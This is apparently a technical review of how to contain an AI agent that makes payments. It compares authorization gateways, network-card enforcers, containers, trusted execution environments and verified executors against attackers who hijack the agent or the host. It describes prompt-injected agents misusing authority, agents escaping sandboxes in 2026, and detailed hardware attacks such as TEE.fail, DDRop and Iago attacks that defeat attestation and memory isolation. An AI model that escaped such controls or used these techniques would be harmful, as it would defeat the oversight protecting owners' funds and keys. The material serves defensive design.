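*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. If a clerk in the accounts department asks the agent to pay an invoice, for example, the gateway checks who asked for the payment and whether the policy allows it.

1. The clerk's software signs the message with a secret key that the clerk and the gateway share. The signature is an HMAC, a code that only a holder of the key can compute. It covers the clerk's identifier, the session's identifier, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time.
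2. The gateway rejects the message if its timestamp is outside a 300-second window, the signature is wrong or the nonce has appeared before. Otherwise, it assigns the session to the clerk and makes this the session's active message for a limited period.
3. The agent's software proposes a tool call and includes the identifier of the active message. A call can therefore succeed only for a limited time after an authenticated request.
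4. The gateway applies three checks in order. It first checks that the clerk's role may use the tool. It then compares the arguments with rules on file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of anything written. Finally, it checks that the tool has not reached its limit on calls for the period.
5. The gateway records the decision and returns "allow" or "deny".

By default, the gateway does nothing further, and the agent's own software carries out the call. That wouldn't be enough for the invoice agent, because an attacker who controls the agent's server can ignore a denial. The company would have to turn on an optional module that forwards permitted calls itself and, like Airlock, uses placeholders to keep the bank key away from the agent.

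Authenticating the clerk stops an attacker from gaining the owner's privileges by writing "the owner has approved this" in an email. It does less against an email that persuades the agent to misuse the clerk's own authority. Kodathala acknowledges that only the argument rules and call limits restrict that attack. The published argument rules don't cover payment amounts or running totals, so the company would still have to write its own code to enforce the $500 limit and put it behind the gateway.

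The clerk's signing key also has to stay off the agent's server, or an attacker who took over that server could sign requests as the clerk.

### The audit chain and its readers

aiAuthZ links its log records in a chain of hashes, as Airlock does. If the company has to delete personal data, the gateway erases the encrypted contents of the message but keeps the record and its hash, and the chain still verifies. Someone with full control of the database could recalculate the whole chain, however. The company can detect this only if it regularly saves the latest hash somewhere else.

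The log is also weak evidence for outsiders. The gateway holds the same secret keys as the users, so its operator could have forged any signature in the log. Kodathala suggests public-key signatures for companies that need to convince a third party, though these require more key management and add delay. Even these signatures would show only who signed a request, not which program checked it.

### What the tests measured

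Kodathala gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios and ran each scenario five times. Models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models attempted. Kodathala points out that this follows from the setup, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the tests identified the caller as someone else.

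A comparison on nine cases from a study of real agents is more informative. The full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version without user authentication blocked four. In the other five, the attacker used a tool that the owner legitimately needed, so a policy that couldn't distinguish the owner from the attacker had to permit the tool for both or for neither. Kodathala wrote both versions, so the result is evidence for authenticating users, not evidence that aiAuthZ is better than competing products.

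The test closest to the invoice agent's situation used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, and a policy that allowed payments only to known payees. Two models each faced 20 combinations of a task and an attack. No attack succeeded, even without a defence. In the runs with the gateway, it blocked all seven calls the models made that would have helped the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. The invoice company would have the same problem with each new vendor.

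These experiments provide little evidence about the value of a second machine. Most of them ran the policy engine on its own, and it would have made the same decisions inside the agent's process. In one live test, the gateway ran on a separate virtual machine and refused a shell command from a user who wasn't the owner. Kodathala leaves a direct comparison with defences inside the agent's process to future work. The stated delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds covers the decision but not the network trip, although either would be small beside a model call of 1.1 to 12.5 seconds.

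The main argument for separation is therefore that an attacker can't steal a key from a machine that doesn't have it. This is convincing without an experiment, provided the company checks its network and its administrators' accounts.

### An enforcer on the network card

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and software. If all of a server's traffic passes through the card, a program on the card can block traffic even after an attacker has taken over the server. The card is therefore something like a second machine inside the server.

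*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a design of this kind for the BlueField-4 card. The agent runs on the server's main processor, and Sentry runs on the card. One part of Sentry is a proxy that inspects traffic in both directions between the agent and the outside. Another reads the server's memory to see what is running, so it doesn't need the agent to report its own behaviour. According to NVIDIA's guide for the previous generation of the card, *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), the memory reader's reports can include new processes, their network connections and hashes of running programs. The reader could therefore detect an unapproved program contacting the bank. But it still has to interpret memory that a hostile kernel may have altered.

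Sentry sits on the server's only path to the language model. Cutting that path stops the agent from getting further instructions, but a script the agent has already written can keep running. Enforcing the $500 limit depends more on controlling the path to the bank. According to NVIDIA, BlueField-4 controls all network traffic to and from the compute node in its Rubin platform, so the card could also restrict the path to the bank.

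The bank key is harder to protect. Sentry works alongside OpenShell, whose supervisor holds the real credentials, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page. But OpenShell runs on the server's main processor, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could probably take the key from the supervisor. The card might then block a suspicious payment, but the attacker would still have the key. To match the protection of a separate machine, the company would have to keep both the key and the payment check on the card.

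Slides from the Netdev conference show a card placed in front of the tools rather than in front of the agent. The encrypted connection from the agent's machine ends at the card, which rejects invalid requests before they reach the tool servers. This placement is closer to an executor because the check protects the tools wherever a request comes from.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, even if the host is compromised. To support this, its documents describe the design but report no results from attacks on the card. The company running the invoice agent would have to trust the card's hardware, firmware and proxy, and anyone who can change its policy. It would also have to buy supported hardware, as Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes. For a single invoice agent, a small second server would be enough and less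 trouble.

### Containers on the agent's own machine

A container is a group of processes whose access to files, the network and other processes is restricted by the kernel. It is much cheaper than another machine, but all containers on a server share one kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel can escape from one container and reach the others.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of separation to restrict the tools that an agent calls through the Model Context Protocol. Many such tools run on the user's computer with all the agent's privileges. One malicious example is presented as a Google Maps place search but contacts a different internet address, which it assembles from a list of character codes. AgentBound gives each tool a manifest, modelled on the permissions of Android apps, that lists the files, network addresses and secrets the tool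 needs. An enforcement engine blocks access to everything else.

Bühler and colleagues collected 296 popular tool servers and generated manifests from their source code. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. The engine blocked most of the attacks in a set of malicious servers and added only 0.6 milliseconds of delay on average.

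However, AgentBound's threat model assumes malicious tools and a benign agent, although the tools may mislead it. Its boundary depends on Docker, the program that manages the containers, and on the host's kernel. An agent that took over the kernel could disable the enforcement engine and read any secret on the machine. Agents escaped from sandboxes several times in 2026, so the company shouldn't rely on a container alone to protect its bank key.

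NVIDIA tested OpenShell, which also relies on the kernel, in twelve sessions where agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy, and no agent wrote to the repository. This is good evidence for checking policies outside the agent, but little evidence of how well OpenShell would withstand an attack on the kernel.

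### Agent, operator and outside party

An ordinary second machine protects the executor from the agent, but the machine's operator can still read the bank key and change the limit. Supporters of TEEs often worry about that operator. They may also want to give an outside party, such as a customer or auditor, evidence of which executor is running.

| | Container on the agent's machine | Network card | Ordinary second machine | TEE on the agent's machine |
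|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent controls its machine's kernel | Fails | Traffic rules can hold, but keys on the main processor are exposed | Holds | Holds, but the clock and stored counter need outside help |
| Operator of the executor's machine is dishonest | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds, except against physical attacks and shutdown |
| Outsider wants to know which executor ran | Must trust the operator | Must trust the card's operator | Must trust the operator | Can check the attestation |

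A company can also combine the last two columns by running the executor in a TEE on a second machine. The agent and executor then share no processor or disk, and the second machine's operator can't read the key.

### A laptop, a company's servers and a rented cloud

To choose between these designs, the company needs to know who operates the executor's machine, whether the agent could get into it, where its actions take effect, and whether an outsider needs evidence.

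Suppose first that a freelancer runs the invoice agent on a personal laptop. The operator also owns the money, so the main danger is that the agent takes over the laptop. Payments happen at the bank, which the executor can reach from anywhere, so the freelancer can run the executor on a small rented server. A hijacked laptop could still show one payee while proposing another, so any confirmation should appear on a different device, such as a phone.

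A remote executor can't prevent damage on the laptop, such as deleted files. Preventing that requires a boundary on the laptop, and a TEE is attractive if there is no second machine. But Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are features of server processors, so most laptop owners have to use an ordinary virtual machine or a container. For employees, NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends using the laptop only as a screen and keyboard and running the agent in a virtual machine that the employer manages. The employer then controls both the agent's machine and the executor's.

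Ordinary separation works best on a company's own servers. The company can put the agent and executor on different physical machines, give them different administrator accounts and let only payment proposals through the firewall. Two virtual machines on one server would be weaker, because a flaw in the hypervisor could expose both.

A dishonest administrator could still raise the limit. A TEE prevents this only if the administrator can't also change the measurement that the key server expects, so the company has to divide these duties between people even with a TEE. Requiring two people to approve each policy change, and asking the bank to enforce its own limit, would probably be enough for $500 a day.

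In a rented cloud, the provider operates both machines. Two ordinary virtual machines isolate the agent from the executor as long as the provider's hypervisor is secure, but the provider could read the bank key. If that is unacceptable, the company can use a TEE, or leave the agent in the cloud and run the executor in its own office. The office machine would have to be available for every payment, and the company might patch and guard it less carefully than a cloud provider would. Running the executor in the office is reasonable for a few invoices a day. A company with thousands of agents in several countries would have a better reason to use TEEs.

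The answer changes again if the money belongs to somebody else. Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs the agent and holds its clients' bank keys. A second machine in the firm's office protects the clients from the agent, but not from the firm. With a TEE, a client can review the executor's source code, check the attestation and release the bank key only to that program.

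## First disagreement: how much code still has to be correct

A client who releases a bank key to an attested executor stops depending on the honesty of the bookkeeping firm's administrators and starts depending on the processor's firmware, the keys behind the attestation report and the program that checks the report. Supporters of TEEs say that this exchange makes the TCB smaller, but that depends on how one counts.

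### Five lists for the invoice executor

The table starts with the shared server and shows how the TCB for the $500 limit changes in four other arrangements. The separate machine is a physical server the company owns. The other three run on the agent's server, and the verified core runs inside a confidential virtual machine. A dash means the arrangement doesn't involve the item.

| Item | Shared server | Separate machine | Confidential virtual machine | Small process enclave | Verified core in a TEE |
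|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor code | On the list | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays, partly proved |
| Language runtime and libraries | On the list | Stays | Stays | Stays, usually fewer | Stays |
| Kernel the agent runs on | On the list | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Executor's own kernel | – | New | New | – | New |
| Hypervisor | On the list | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Processor and basic firmware | On the list | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
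| Firmware or microcode for the TEE | – | – | New | New | New |
| Manufacturer's signing keys | – | – | New | New | New |
| Attestation verifier | – | – | New | New | New |
| Machine's administrators | On the list | Stays | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Policy author | On the list | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Key store | On the list | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Outside ledger for the total and date | – | – | New | New | New |
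| Specification and proof checker | – | – | – | – | New |

The shared server has eight items, the separate machine seven, the enclave nine, the confidential virtual machine ten and the verified core eleven. These totals do not make a sensible security ranking, because they put the shared server ahead of every TEE and count a whole hypervisor the same as one signing key. They also depend on how finely one divides the list. Bodea and colleagues describe Omega's TCB as two items, the confidential-computing hardware and the trusted runtime, but the runtime includes a policy engine, an orchestrator and everything that handles input and output.

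The rows are more useful than the totals. All four alternatives remove the kernel that the agent can attack directly from the trusted computing base, but only the TEEs also remove the machine's administrators, and none removes the policy author. Of the new items, a company is most likely to get the verifier wrong itself, because it has to interpret the attestation correctly. *When Agents Handle Secrets* points out that attestation helps only if the party relying on it can interpret both the platform's claims and the identity of the code.

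### Counting Airlock's code

Abdollahi and colleagues set out to build isolation with a small TCB, and they published the size of each part they wrote. These are the parts they added to the supervisor's confidential virtual machine:

| Part | Lines added | What it handles from the workload |
|---|---|---|
| File-system backend | 2,201 | Every file request |
| Driver that starts the agent's sandbox | 1,889 | Replies from the workload's launcher |
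| Audit ledger | 1,731 | Records of files and destinations the workload chose |
| Socket backend | 1,189 | Setup of the message queues |
| Library shared by both backends | 1,102 | The queues in shared memory |
| File policy engine | 552 | The path and user ID in each file request |
| Code that delivers file policies | 166 | Nothing directly |
| Total | 8,830 | |

The policy engine is about 6% of the total. Another 629 lines went into the CCA firmware, and the guest kernels needed changes too, including a 1,374-line driver for signals between the two machines. The 679 lines that run on the host don't count as trusted code, because the design already treats the host as hostile.

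The 8,830 lines are close in number to seL4's lines of C, which took about 20 person-years to prove correct. Nobody has proved Airlock's lines correct, although they are written in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that C allows.

This total leaves out the code that Airlock took from elsewhere. The supervisor's machine also contains Linux 6.12 and Nvidia's OpenShell supervisor and gateway, and beneath it are Arm's monitor and the rest of the CCA firmware. Abdollahi and colleagues don't give sizes for these. The Linux source tree has tens of millions of lines, and even the fraction that one virtual machine uses is far larger than all of Airlock's additions. An operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions was already too large to meet Anderson's size requirement.

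The workload's machine runs the same version of Linux as the machine with the trusted kernel, so Airlock replaces one trusted kernel with another without reducing the number of lines that must be trusted. It improves on the earlier arrangement by letting the agent send only file and network requests to the trusted kernel's machine.

A choice made for speed reduces this advantage. Airlock's socket backend can process the workload's messages in an ordinary program or in the supervisor machine's kernel. The kernel was faster, so Abdollahi and colleagues made it the default. A bug in the kernel code could give an attacker the whole trusted machine, including the policy engine, whereas one in an ordinary program might give them only that program's privileges. The choice hardly affects the number of lines Airlock added.

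*RealmEye* (2026) addresses a related weakness. A confidential virtual machine still runs a full operating system, which an attacker can take over through the network or a malicious software package. RealmEye scans the machine's memory from the CCA firmware for signs of a takeover. This could catch an intruder in the executor's kernel, but it adds code to the firmware that every protected machine depends on. In one mode, the hypervisor relays each scan request, so it can warn the intruder in advance.

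### A Python interpreter and a language model

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that checks an agent's operations against permissions, policies and budgets. Zhang's unusually frank list of what is in the TCB includes the managers that do the checking, the Python interpreter, the storage backend, the host operating system and the human operator who approves requests. If the user turns on the graphical interface, the TCB also includes the interface's files, the supply chain of its dependencies, and Electron, a framework that builds desktop programs from web-browser components. Changing one setting can therefore add a browser's worth of code to the TCB. Zhang doesn't claim to provide a kernel-grade sandbox.

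*AgentKernel* also relies on language models. In it, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a security layer between agents and their models, tools and storage. Their threat model lists as trusted a registry of agent identities, the local security kernel, three adapters, the part of Linux that restricts running programs, and the cryptography. They later add two components that use language models. One screens incoming content for attempts to manipulate the agent, and the other judges whether a doubtful action fits the user's goal. They write that both "sit *inside* the trusted computing base" because their decisions affect what reaches the agent and what it may do. They describe the combined TCB as large and not yet minimized.

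They are right to count these models, but whether a model belongs on the list for the $500 limit depends on what its answer can change. Suppose ordinary code checks the payee and the total, and a model can then refuse the payment as suspicious. If an attacker fools the model, the payment still has to pass the code's check on the total, so the limit doesn't depend on the model. If the code instead sends some payments above the limit to a model that can approve them, a single invoice that fools the model can break the limit. Zou and colleagues ask whether deterministic checks could replace the model that judges actions, and for a payment limit they clearly could.

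*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) instead puts the policy engine, the permission checks and the audit system inside the TCB, and leaves out language models and other classifiers because their outputs may be wrong. It acknowledges that some policies may depend on a classifier, for example to decide whether data is sensitive, and that the deterministic part then enforces only the classifier's decision. But if an attacker can get a confidential file labelled as public, the policy engine will correctly enforce the wrong label. The classifier is therefore part of the TCB for a guarantee about confidential files, even though the paper leaves it out.

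### Why a large kernel and a small parser can carry the same risk

A rough formula shows what a line count misses. For each component i on the list, let nᵢ be its size in thousands of lines, dᵢ the number of security flaws per thousand lines, and eᵢ the share of those flaws that an attacker in a given position can reach and exploit. The expected number of usable flaws is

F = Σ nᵢ dᵢ eᵢ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kernel has a million lines and one flaw per thousand lines, but the agent can reach and exploit only one flaw in 10,000. The kernel contributes 1,000 × 1 × 0.0001 = 0.1 to F. A parser that reads everything the agent sends might have 2,000 lines and the same density of flaws, but the agent might be able to exploit one flaw in 20. The parser contributes 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.1, the same as a kernel 500 times its size.

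A line count measures only n. A safer language, careful review or a proof lowers d, while a narrow interface lowers e. Deleting code that no attacker can reach lowers the count without making the executor safer. Size still matters in one respect, because people can review or verify a small component much more thoroughly.

The formula also ignores how much damage each flaw does, which matters for a TEE's firmware. Intel TDX relies on software called the TDX Module to keep protected machines apart from the host. Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud reviewed the module's code before release and found 10 confirmed vulnerabilities. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 review of later features by Google and Intel. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports that this review found five vulnerabilities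 and 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements.

One of the five vulnerabilities involved the feature for moving a running machine between servers. According to CRN's trade-press report *Intel*, a malicious host could change a protected machine's setting from "migratable" to "debug" and then read its entire decrypted state, even after the machine passed attestation. This would expose the invoice executor's bank key. Intel has patched all five.

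These findings don't show that the TDX Module is worse than an ordinary hypervisor, since nobody reviewed the two in the same way. Supporters of TEEs can fairly say that Google was able to examine the module closely because it is a distinct component with public source code. But firmware that has needed two rounds of repairs should still be counted as a real risk.

### Requests from the agent and answers from the host

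An executor in a TEE receives hostile input from both the agent, which sends it proposals, and the host, which supplies services such as memory, files and network connections.

Airlock's shared memory is an example of the first. The workload's driver writes a header that gives the position, size and format of each message queue, and the trusted backend uses the header to find the data. An attacker who controls the workload's kernel can write any numbers there, so the backend has to reject a queue that extends beyond the shared region. It also has to copy each number into private memory before checking it, because otherwise the attacker could change the number between the check and its use. One missing check could let the attacker take over the backend.

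Attacks from the host are easier to overlook because programmers normally trust the operating system. Checkoway and Shacham (2013), in *Iago Attacks*, considered a program whose memory the kernel can neither read nor alter. The program still relies on the kernel for services through system calls, and a malicious kernel can return false results. They named the attacks after Iago because the kernel makes the program harm itself merely by communicating with it.

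1. The program asks the kernel for 1,024 bytes of new memory.
2. The kernel returns an address inside the program's stack, where the program keeps a record of which instruction to run after each function ends.
3. The program reads up to 1,024 bytes of input into what it takes to be empty memory and overwrites that record.
4. When the function ends, the program jumps to an instruction of the attacker's choice.

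The protection held throughout, since the kernel never touched the program's memory, but the program did the damage itself. Checkoway and Shacham extended the attack to any Linux program that uses the standard function for requesting memory, even one that does nothing else. To build their malicious kernel, they added or deleted 141 lines of Linux and wrote a module with a 354-line core and 111 lines for this attack. They tested the attacks on ordinary Linux and don't claim to have broken any particular protection system.

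Their second example is a replay attack on the Apache web server. Apache ran several processes that started with the same supply of random numbers, and each process mixed in its process number and the time to make its numbers different. A malicious kernel could record a customer's encrypted connection, start a new process with the same process number and time, and replay the recording. The server would accept it and could repeat the customer's money transfer. The attack relied on an older key exchange method that the current version of TLS no longer supports, but it is still a useful warning because few programmers would expect security to depend on a process number.

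These attacks complicate the comparison between an enclave and a confidential virtual machine. The enclave contains less code, but the untrusted kernel answers its system calls, so it is directly exposed to Iago attacks. Some designs put a library version of the operating system in the enclave to answer most calls, which brings back much of the code the enclave was meant to leave out. A confidential virtual machine answers system calls with its own kernel, but that kernel still takes interrupts, device data and a description of the hardware from the host.

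Researchers have attacked this interface too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) recounts an attack that uses the hardware description, which can contain small programs for the guest's kernel to run. The boot measurement doesn't cover this description, so a malicious host could use it to inject code into the kernel. In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) injected interrupts at chosen moments to bypass password checks on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX.

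Checkoway and Shacham conclude that this kind of protection suits specialised programs with a small, carefully considered interface better than it suits existing programs moved inside unchanged. The invoice executor can be such a specialised program. It can reserve all its memory at startup, get random numbers from the processor, and accept messages from the bank and the ledger only if their authentication codes are valid. The host could then do little more than withhold data.

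Developers can also prove that such an interface is safe. *BesFS* (Shinde et al., 2018) specifies a set of enclave file operations that withstand false replies from the operating system, and proves 118 lemmas and two main theorems about them in 3,676 lines of Coq.

### Putting the proved program in the TEE

Each technique supports an assumption the other depends on. A TEE keeps the host from altering the proved program, and a proof gives the company reason to trust the program it has measured.

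To combine a trusted execution environment with verified code, a developer proves the executor's source code correct and gives the key server the measurement of a reproducible build. The proof covers the source code but the measurement covers the compiled program, so a company has to either trust the compiler or extend the proof to the machine code, as with seL4.

The theorem also has to change. The earlier version covered every sequence of proposals from the agent. Inside a TEE, it should cover the host's replies too:

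*For every sequence of messages m from the agent and every sequence of replies h from the host, the orders that the executor signs in one day total at most 50,000 cents.*

Suppose the executor keeps its running total p on the host's disk. After a restart, p comes from h, and the host can supply an old file from that morning, resetting p to 0 even if the executor has already signed orders for 50,000 cents. The proof requires p to equal the sum of the approved payments, so the proof checker rejects this step, revealing the rollback attack even if the developer hadn't thought of it. If the executor gets its total from an outside ledger, the proof can succeed, but its assumptions then include that the ledger reports the correct total and that its signing key is secure.

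This works only if the proof includes an accurate description of what the host can do. If the description leaves out interrupts, the theorem won't rule out an attack like Heckler. A proof of the core alone is worth more in an enclave, or on a kernel such as seL4, than on Linux, where a takeover of the kernel would still expose the bank key.

### A fairer test than counting lines

A better measurement would be how much effort it takes to break the $500 limit. Researchers could run the same executor in all five arrangements with a dummy bank account. Some attackers would start with full control of the agent's kernel and others with full control of the host. All would have the same time and budget, and researchers would record how much effort it took to get $501 out of the account or steal a decoy key. AI tools make repeated trials more practical, and Google already used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its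 TDX review. None of the agent systems discussed here has a published comparison of this kind.

As Anderson warned, a failed attack proves little, so researchers could also do a historical study, which would take less work. They would take every flaw published in the past three years in Linux, the main hypervisors and TEE firmware, and work out which arrangements each one would have broken. This would give a direct estimate of how many known flaws matter from each starting position. The estimate would be biased in favour of new components, such as the CCA firmware, because fewer people have looked for bugs in them.

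## Second disagreement: whether the hardware boundary holds

A flaw in the processor or its firmware can expose the bank key, however little software a company trusts. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least nine attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD servers. Four need someone to attach a device to the server's memory. The other five run entirely in software, but the attacker must already control the host.

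In the table, "host" means control of the hypervisor, and "BIOS" means control of the firmware that starts the server's main processor. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Public since | Attack | Platform | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Physical | Attestation key | Outside the threat model |
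| October 2025 | Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Physical | Enclave memory on Intel, false attestation on AMD | Outside the threat model |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical and host | Attestation key on Intel, a program's signing keys on AMD | Outside the threat model |
| January 2026 | StackWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | Host | Control of the protected program, and its keys | Microcode updates in July and October 2025 |
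| April 2026 | Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Host and BIOS | Reading and changing memory, false attestation | Firmware updates |
| May 2026 | Milan root seed extraction | AMD SEV-SNP, first generation | Host and BIOS | The secret behind a chip's attestation keys | No action on the extraction itself |
| September 2026 | DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Brief physical access, and host | Memory and false attestation on TDX, less on AMD | Outside the threat model |
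| November 2026 | Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Host, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Reading and changing memory, false attestation | Firmware dated August, more due in December |
| November 2026 | Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Host | Register contents, including keys, and some memory | Microcode dated August, more due in November |

### What each loss means for the executor

An attacker who breaks the TEE's secrecy can read the bank key and make payments without the executor. Skyfall, an attack on AMD processors, breaks this secrecy. AMD's designers assumed that the processor leaves none of a protected machine's state where the host can sample it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that a team from ETH Zurich and Google found some of that state in the processor's cache and recovered a disk-encryption key from it. The team made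 this easier by changing the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, but says a real attacker could manage without that change. A stolen bank key works until the bank replaces it, even if the company has already repaired its server.

An attacker who breaks integrity can alter the check. StackWarp, an attack developed by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, lets the host disturb the stack pointer through a processor setting that AMD had not documented. A program uses the stack pointer to find its working data and its next instructions. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the researchers bypassed password checks and ran their own code in a protected machine's kernel. In the invoice executor, they could have skipped the comparison with $500. They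 also recovered a private key from one faulty signature, so an attack on integrity can expose the company's secrets too. A machine-checked proof of the executor wouldn't have helped, because it holds only if the processor runs the instructions as documented.

Integrity can also fail without any change to the program. In DDRop, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module discards selected writes, so the processor later reads an old value. Suppose the day's total is $320 and the executor pays $180. It writes the new total of $500 to memory, but the board discards the write. The executor next reads $320 and allows another $180. SEV-SNP's guarantee that a read either returns the last value written or fails covers attacks by the host's software, but not by a device on the memory bus.

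If attestation fails, an impostor can receive the credentials. With Mior, Fabricked or DDRop, an attacker uses a compromised server to get a genuine signature on a report with a false measurement. Battering RAM had the same effect on AMD servers, where the secure processor certified a backdoored virtual machine as legitimate (Keysight, 2025).

A stolen attestation key is worse because the attacker can use it on any computer. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such a key from an Intel server whose status was fully up to date. They could then sign reports for programs running outside any TEE. With such a key, an attacker could forge a report that passes every check on the company's key server, and so receive the bank key. The attacker wouldn't need physical access to the company's server, because they could extract an attestation key from a second-hand server of the same kind.

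### One formula behind four attacks

WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all take advantage of the way server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. If m is a block of data, a its address and k the virtual machine's key, the processor stores

c = E(k, a, m).

Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, and this causes two problems.

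An observer can recognise repeated values in encrypted memory without decrypting them. Suppose the executor stores the result of each check at a fixed address, as 1 for "allow" and 0 for "block". The observer would see only two ciphertexts there, and would know which one meant "allow" after one payment went through. Learning these results reveals little, but when a program signs something, the values it reads can depend on its private key, so an observer who recognises them can work out the key. WireTap and TEE.fail were attacks of this type.

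Old ciphertext also decrypts as if it were current, because decryption depends only on k and a. Battering RAM used this to replay or corrupt encrypted memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing property freshness.

The processor could solve both problems by including a number v that increases with every write:

c = E(k, a, v, m).

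Equal values would then look different, and old ciphertext would fail to decrypt properly. But v has to be stored where an attacker can't restore an old copy, which is the same problem the executor has with its spending counter on disk. With 8 bytes of counter for each 64-byte block, a server with 1 TB of memory would also need 128 GB for counters.

Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to Intel's need to protect more memory. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not use deterministic encryption, but it could protect only 512 MB. Intel replaced this stronger scheme with deterministic encryption to reach 1 TB on servers. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine, so current processors will have the weakness for as long as they are in use.

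AMD's ciphertext hiding feature is one partial defence. It stops the hypervisor from reading a protected machine's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop an attacker with a probe on the wires. Chuang and colleagues used such a probe to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a protected machine. The code they attacked takes the same time whatever the key is, which is the standard defence against timing attacks but doesn't hide repeated ciphertext.

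Intel TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers could read a victim's memory only in the weaker default mode. In the optional mode, they could still forge the attestation of a machine they had started themselves, because that machine's memory was encrypted under its own key. If an executor's owner chose the stronger mode, the attack could not read the executor's memory, but an attacker could still use a forged attestation to request the bank key from the key server.

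### The same table, broken twice

Fabricked and Mior both attack the Reverse Map Table, SEV-SNP's record of page ownership, rather than its encryption. The Secure Processor fills in the table while the server starts, and AMD assumed in its design that these writes would reach main memory. However, they travel over an internal network partly configured by the BIOS, which is untrusted in AMD's own threat model.

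A team at ETH Zurich published Fabricked in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack succeeded every time, and that the server still reported a successful start although the table was never properly set up. AMD issued firmware updates for three generations of processors. Some of the same researchers then achieved a similar result with Mior, which exploits a different flaw in the routing. It worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor model they tested, even with ciphertext hiding on. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the project's own page, calls the attack software-only. The project's site also lists the attacks BreakFAST and Staleus.

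The second attack shows that repairing one flaw is weak evidence that the mechanism around it is secure. It also shows a limit of proofs about isolation layers. VeriSMo's theorem is about a model of the processor in which the Reverse Map Table works, so it does not apply to a server where the table was never set up.

### Signals that the host can measure

A side channel lets the host infer a secret from something it can legitimately observe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reviews several side channels in AMD's processors. Researchers have recovered cryptographic secrets from performance counters, which count events such as memory accesses, and from power readings. The host can also interrupt a protected machine after nearly every instruction, which makes other measurements much more precise. AMD has responded in recent processors by giving protected machines their own view of the performance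 counters.

Most of what the invoice executor does would reveal little through side channels. For example, an attacker who learned from timing that a vendor was near the end of the list would gain almost nothing. The exception is the bank key, which the executor uses repeatedly while the host can observe the executor. A company worried about side channels can have another machine, such as its key server, hold the key and sign the orders, as long as that machine also checks the $500 limit.

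### The vendors' threat model and its critics

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD place attacks like DDRop outside their threat models because they require physical access. Both companies responded to TEE.fail in the same way. This is a reasonable engineering decision in some respects, because large cloud data centres are hard to get into. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which builds on TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. To attach a device to a particular customer's server, an attacker would have to get past all of these, find the right machine and leave without arousing suspicion.

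The vendors also have a fair record of repairing flaws within their threat model. AMD released microcode for StackWarp in July and October 2025, before the public announcement in January 2026, although some embedded processors had to wait until April. Mior's discoverers also point out that their attack gives an attacker nothing new against a conventional virtual machine, which trusts its host anyway. In that sense, a company that moves an existing executor into a TEE is no worse off if the TEE fails. The argument doesn't cover a company that put a bank key on a rented server only because it believed the TEE would protect it.

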